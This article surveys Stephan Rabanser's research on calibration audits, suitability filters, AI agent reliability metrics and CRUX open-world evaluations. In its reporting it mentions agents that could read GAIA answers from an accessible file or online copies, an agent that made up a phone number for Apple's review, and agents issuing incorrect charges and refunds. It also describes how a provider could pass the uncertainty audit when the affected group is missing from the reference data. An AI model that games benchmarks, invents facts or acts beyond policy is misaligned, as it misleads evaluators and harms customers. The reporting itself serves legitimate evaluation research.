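The main evaluation used FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite images for classifying land use, with natural shifts in the data across years and regions. The researchers ran nearly 29,000 trials with a margin of zero, so any fall in accuracy should have prevented a "suitable" result. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 trials where accuracy had fallen by at least 3 points, but it wrongly did so in a few trials where the fall was smaller. It was also cautious, returning "inconclusive" in some trials where accuracy had risen by up to 3 points.

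The number of trials overstates the amount of evidence, because the trials reuse 46 batches of user data and three versions of one classifier, in different combinations with subsets of the original data. The overall success rate on shifted images was 91.9%, but a filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have been right in almost three-quarters of those trials. The rate of false "suitable" results, which was 1.8% on the shifted images, is more informative.

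In theory, the filter can limit that rate to a chosen level, such as 5%. This holds only if the estimated probabilities are well calibrated on both the old and new data, or if their average errors are known. The operator can correct for known errors by adjusting the margin. For example, if the estimates are accurate on the old data but 4 points too high on the new, a margin of 3 points becomes −1. The new data must then appear at least 1 point better than the old to pass.

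But measuring the error on the new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid. Pouget and colleagues suggest that operators periodically label a small sample from users. Their experiments made no such correction, so the good results on satellite images are evidence that the estimates held up on those shifts, not that the guarantee applied. The assumption could easily fail elsewhere, since confidence does not always fall when accuracy does.

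The filter also uses only average accuracy, so it could miss a drop in accuracy for a small group. It covers changes in the inputs but not, for example, changes in how common each category is. It assumes that users supply representative data and that neither side tries to cheat.

### Auditing a model's uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit designed to detect when a provider cheats by making its model falsely uncertain about people it wants to turn away. Rabanser and Papernot wrote the paper with Ali Shahin Shamsabadi of Brave Software, Olive Franzese of the Vector Institute, Xiao Wang of Northwestern University and Adrian Weller of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute. It appeared at ICML 2025.

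The audit relies on calibration. If a model's stated confidence is 45% for a group of people but it is right about 95% of them, its stated uncertainty isn't genuine. An auditor could check this with a reference dataset with known answers, but the institution wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor can't simply trust confidence scores the institution supplies.

A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems. It is a cryptographic procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden information is true, without revealing anything else about that information. The audit has four steps:

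1. The institution makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without disclosing it.
2. For each reference example, it proves that the confidence score really came from that model.
3. Still within the proof, the procedure groups the examples by confidence and compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each group.
4. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every group is below a public limit.

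Checking each group separately matters because an average over the whole dataset can hide a problem that affects few people. The researchers tested the audit on models they had altered to be falsely uncertain about a chosen part of the data. The table gives the calibration gaps in percentage points and the time a laptop needs to prove each reference example.

| Data | Share affected | Average gap before | Average gap after | Gap at the targeted confidence level | Proof time per example |
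|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | 8.4% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from face images | 22.9% | 6.7 | 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 images | 1.0% | 6.6 | 18.2 | 58.5 | under 333 seconds |

On the loan data, the average gap after the change was only 2.9 points, which might be mistaken for ordinary imprecision, while the gap at the targeted confidence level was 11.4 points. The CIFAR-100 average is harder to interpret, because changing the scores of 1% of the examples cannot by itself raise the average gap by almost 12 points. Either the change also affected other images, or the affected images were overrepresented in the data used for the measurement.

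In all four cases, overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing.

A failed audit does not prove dishonesty, because models can become badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues say a failed audit should lead to further investigation. The result also depends on the limit chosen. A limit of 10 points would detect the altered loan model but not the altered income model, while a very strict limit would fail many unaltered models.

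The most serious weakness is that the audit cannot detect the false uncertainty if the reference data leave out the affected group. The institution can then pass with a valid proof. Detection became steadily less reliable as the researchers removed more of the group from the data. An auditor therefore needs some idea of who might be turned away before choosing the data. The institution could supply the data more easily, but then the auditor would have to trust it to include those people.

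Computing time and data transfer also limit the audit. At the speeds in the table, proving 1,000 examples would take about seven minutes for the loan model but almost four days for the face model, and the face model would require exchanging about 1.3 terabytes of data with the auditor. The authors suggest spreading the computation over several machines or using smaller reference sets, though a smaller set is more likely to contain too few people from the affected group.

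## Princeton since 2025: measuring the reliability of AI agents

At Princeton, Rabanser moved from studying single predictions to studying AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to browse, run code or change records. He works with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the sociologist Matthew Salganik. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a Princeton University website with his group's test results, still listed a Princeton address for him in late November 2026.

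### Chance and ignorance

Princeton University published Rabanser's abstract for his seminar of 10 February 2026, "Living with Uncertainty". In it, he distinguishes randomness that nobody can remove from ignorance that better information could reduce. He thinks mistaking ignorance for randomness leads to failures like the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose a bank holds 1,000 mortgages and expects 5% of them to default. If the defaults were independent, more than 75 would be very unlikely. But the 5% might be an average of 2% in normal times and 32% in a housing slump, with a one-in-ten chance of a slump. The bank would then have a one-in-ten chance of about 320 defaults. Studying the housing market could reduce that uncertainty, whereas studying a fair coin can't help predict how it will land.

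The abstract recommends ensembles, abstention and conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It also warns that fluent text from a language model can hide factual errors. Rabanser cites weather forecasting, healthcare and aviation as fields that handle uncertainty well, and wants organisations to reward honesty over false confidence.

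### Twelve measures of an agent's behaviour

Suppose two AI customer-service agents each handle 60% of requests correctly. One always succeeds on the same 60 requests out of 100, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding on each request. A company could send the requests the first agent fails to its staff, but it could not do that with the second, which might fail on any request.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its success rate. It took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, car safety and industrial control, and divided them into twelve metrics. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, and all six authors work at Princeton.

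| Dimension | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | The agent repeats each task five times |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording | Tools fail, data formats change or the request is rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | Compliance, harm | A language model, GPT-4o, looks for broken rules and rates their severity |

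An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent's behaviour is just as repeatable. The least accurate agent on one of the two benchmarks solved 12.9% of the tasks but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as an agent that solved 79.2%.

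Two metrics compare an agent's steps across runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. If an agent searches, reads and writes in one run, and reads, searches and writes in another, the mix is identical and scores 1, but the order scores 0.33 because two of the three steps differ. Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

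The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and this version of the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

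Rabanser and his co-authors tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the remaining 26.

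Those errors had affected calibration scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration score was 0.77 on the 26 verified tasks and 0.56 on the original set, according to *Provider*, the page on Google's models in Princeton University's tracker.

### Results by dimension

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that about two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, which has more open-ended tasks. The table compares earlier and later models. The Gemini scores come from the tracker's Google page, and the scores for the other two models come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

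| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to wording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
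| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page on that test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, which means that in five attempts per task, it succeeded at least once and failed at least once on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

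Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination often did not. Between the two Gemini Flash models, the calibration score on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The newer model's stated confidence was closer to its average success rate but less useful for deciding which answers to check. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, including between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but the benchmark has only 26 tasks, so small differences mean little.

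Most agents coped well with technical faults. On GAIA, 12 of the 15 kept at least 99% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all kept at least 91% when data formats changed. But the fault test was mild, because most injected faults were fixed before they reached the agent. The program injects faults into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, it then retries each faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. The authors acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the disruptions agents encounter in use.

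Rephrasing the requests lowered accuracy more. GPT-4o rewrote each request the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. The protocol describes no separate check that the rewritten requests kept their meaning, so unclear wording may explain some of the decline.

Safety violations became much less common in recent models, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most frequent kind. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.60 on a scale where medium counts as 0.5 and high as 1. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.96. The score is high more because violations were rare than because they could do little harm.

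### How far the conclusion holds

In February 2026, the group presented an earlier version of the study, covering 14 models and 18 months of releases, to a wider audience in *New Paper*. In it, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave three reasons why they might be wrong.

The choice of metrics is partly subjective, so they fixed the list before running the experiments to keep their expectations about slow progress from influencing it.

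Rabanser and colleagues also considered whether reliability would stop mattering once agents were accurate enough, since a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent and users might tolerate unpredictable errors in 1% of cases. They replied that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it.

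Finally, reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. The authors rejected that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They presented this as a judgement to be checked against future results.

Rabanser and his co-authors wrote that they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise reliability. This is only partly true of the overall score, because an agent that always reports full confidence has a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy. Between the two Gemini Flash models on τ-bench, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.8% and predictability from 0.60 to 0.82, while discrimination stayed close to chance. Predictability contributed over half of that family's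 gain in overall reliability, although the models' confidence scores became no better at identifying failures.

High accuracy also limits how low outcome consistency can go. At 95% accuracy, it cannot fall below 0.81, because agents fail too rarely for many tasks to be unpredictable. The separate metrics are therefore better evidence than the overall score, and the case for a lasting weakness is strongest for consistency on GAIA and for discrimination.

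Four outside readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, alerted the authors to a mistake in the first version. Its formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times in five. The authors replaced it with (2p − 1)². The correction could only raise scores, so the post's range of 30% to 75% is out of date.

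The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find the answers to GAIA questions, including a file in a directory the agents could access and copies of the benchmark online. Princeton University credits Adam Stein and David Brown with important work on such leaks across many benchmarks.

Questions from ICML reviewers about the framing led Rabanser and his co-authors to consider a title that emphasised measurement. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. The authors replied that, for agents, nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks to include or which conditions apply. They kept the title because other researchers already knew and cited the paper, but added that their metrics are a working approach and do not redefine reliability.

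Another objection was that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would score well on consistency but be of little use. They answered this by letting users leave out metrics that do not suit their purpose. They also distinguished tools whose output a person reviews from agents that act alone, which need much higher reliability.

Each benchmark gave the agents only one set of tools and instructions, and different software could change the results. By late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 agents, the newest from May. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models. Princeton University has paused updates to an older leaderboard of agents' accuracy so it can concentrate on reliability.

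### Advice to the US government

On 9 March 2026, Rabanser was the first of five signatories to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The others were Sayash Kapoor, Peter Kirgis, Mihir Kshirsagar and Narayanan. They wrote to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards institute, and stated that the views were their own.

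The government had asked about attacks on agents, hidden backdoors and harm from models that nobody had tampered with, and the response concentrated on the last of these. It gave the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, and so enforces the airline's policy inconsistently.

The signatories asked for standard reliability tests, checks on benchmark quality and guidance for particular uses, such as healthcare and finance. They recommended that organisations set minimum scores before deploying an agent, retest it after updates and make its actions reversible where no person reviews them.

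The response relied on results from the 14-model study that predate the correction to outcome consistency. It also overstates the evidence when it concludes that reliability failures "have not diminished with capability progress", since the same document reports improvements in calibration and safety.

### Testing agents on long, real tasks

Benchmarks need tasks that a program can score automatically, which leaves out much of what people want agents to do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for adding open-world evaluations to benchmarks. In these evaluations, researchers give an agent a long, real task and closely read the records of a few runs. Rabanser is one of the paper's 18 authors. The paper introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that runs such evaluations regularly.

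In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides programming, it had to write a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for the review process. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

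Unlike the reliability study, this test aims to find out what an agent can do under good conditions, so people may help it past incidental obstacles. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such demonstrations are weak evidence about a typical attempt, but value them as early warnings. They told Apple about the result four weeks before making it public, because agents might soon be able to flood the App Store with apps.

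### Agents as AI researchers

In another CRUX test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. Rabanser was on the project's five-person core team and had co-written one of the papers. It returns to the subject of his first reliability paper, detecting distribution shift, this time in models pretrained to make predictions from tables. His co-author Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the agent's answer. The other paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines how to control the "personas" that language models adopt.

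Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. People still had to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Eleven collaborators had answered a question about engineering beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

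The research was much weaker. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on distribution shift scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after small experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tested six statistics, found no useful signal and concluded that none existed, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". He also judged the paper's contribution to be a fraction of that of the suitability-filter work by Pouget, Rabanser and their co-authors.

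The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms overlapped with those of the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

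The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and much of the other material so that others could judge. AI-written papers had passed blind review before. In 2025, the ACL conference accepted one by a system called Zochi, which had human help preparing the manuscript. The CRUX authors object that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes.

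Two research questions cannot show how agents perform across AI research, much of which consists of improving a known score. The authors planned follow-up tests on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The August results describe systems from mid-2026 and may not hold for the stronger models released since.
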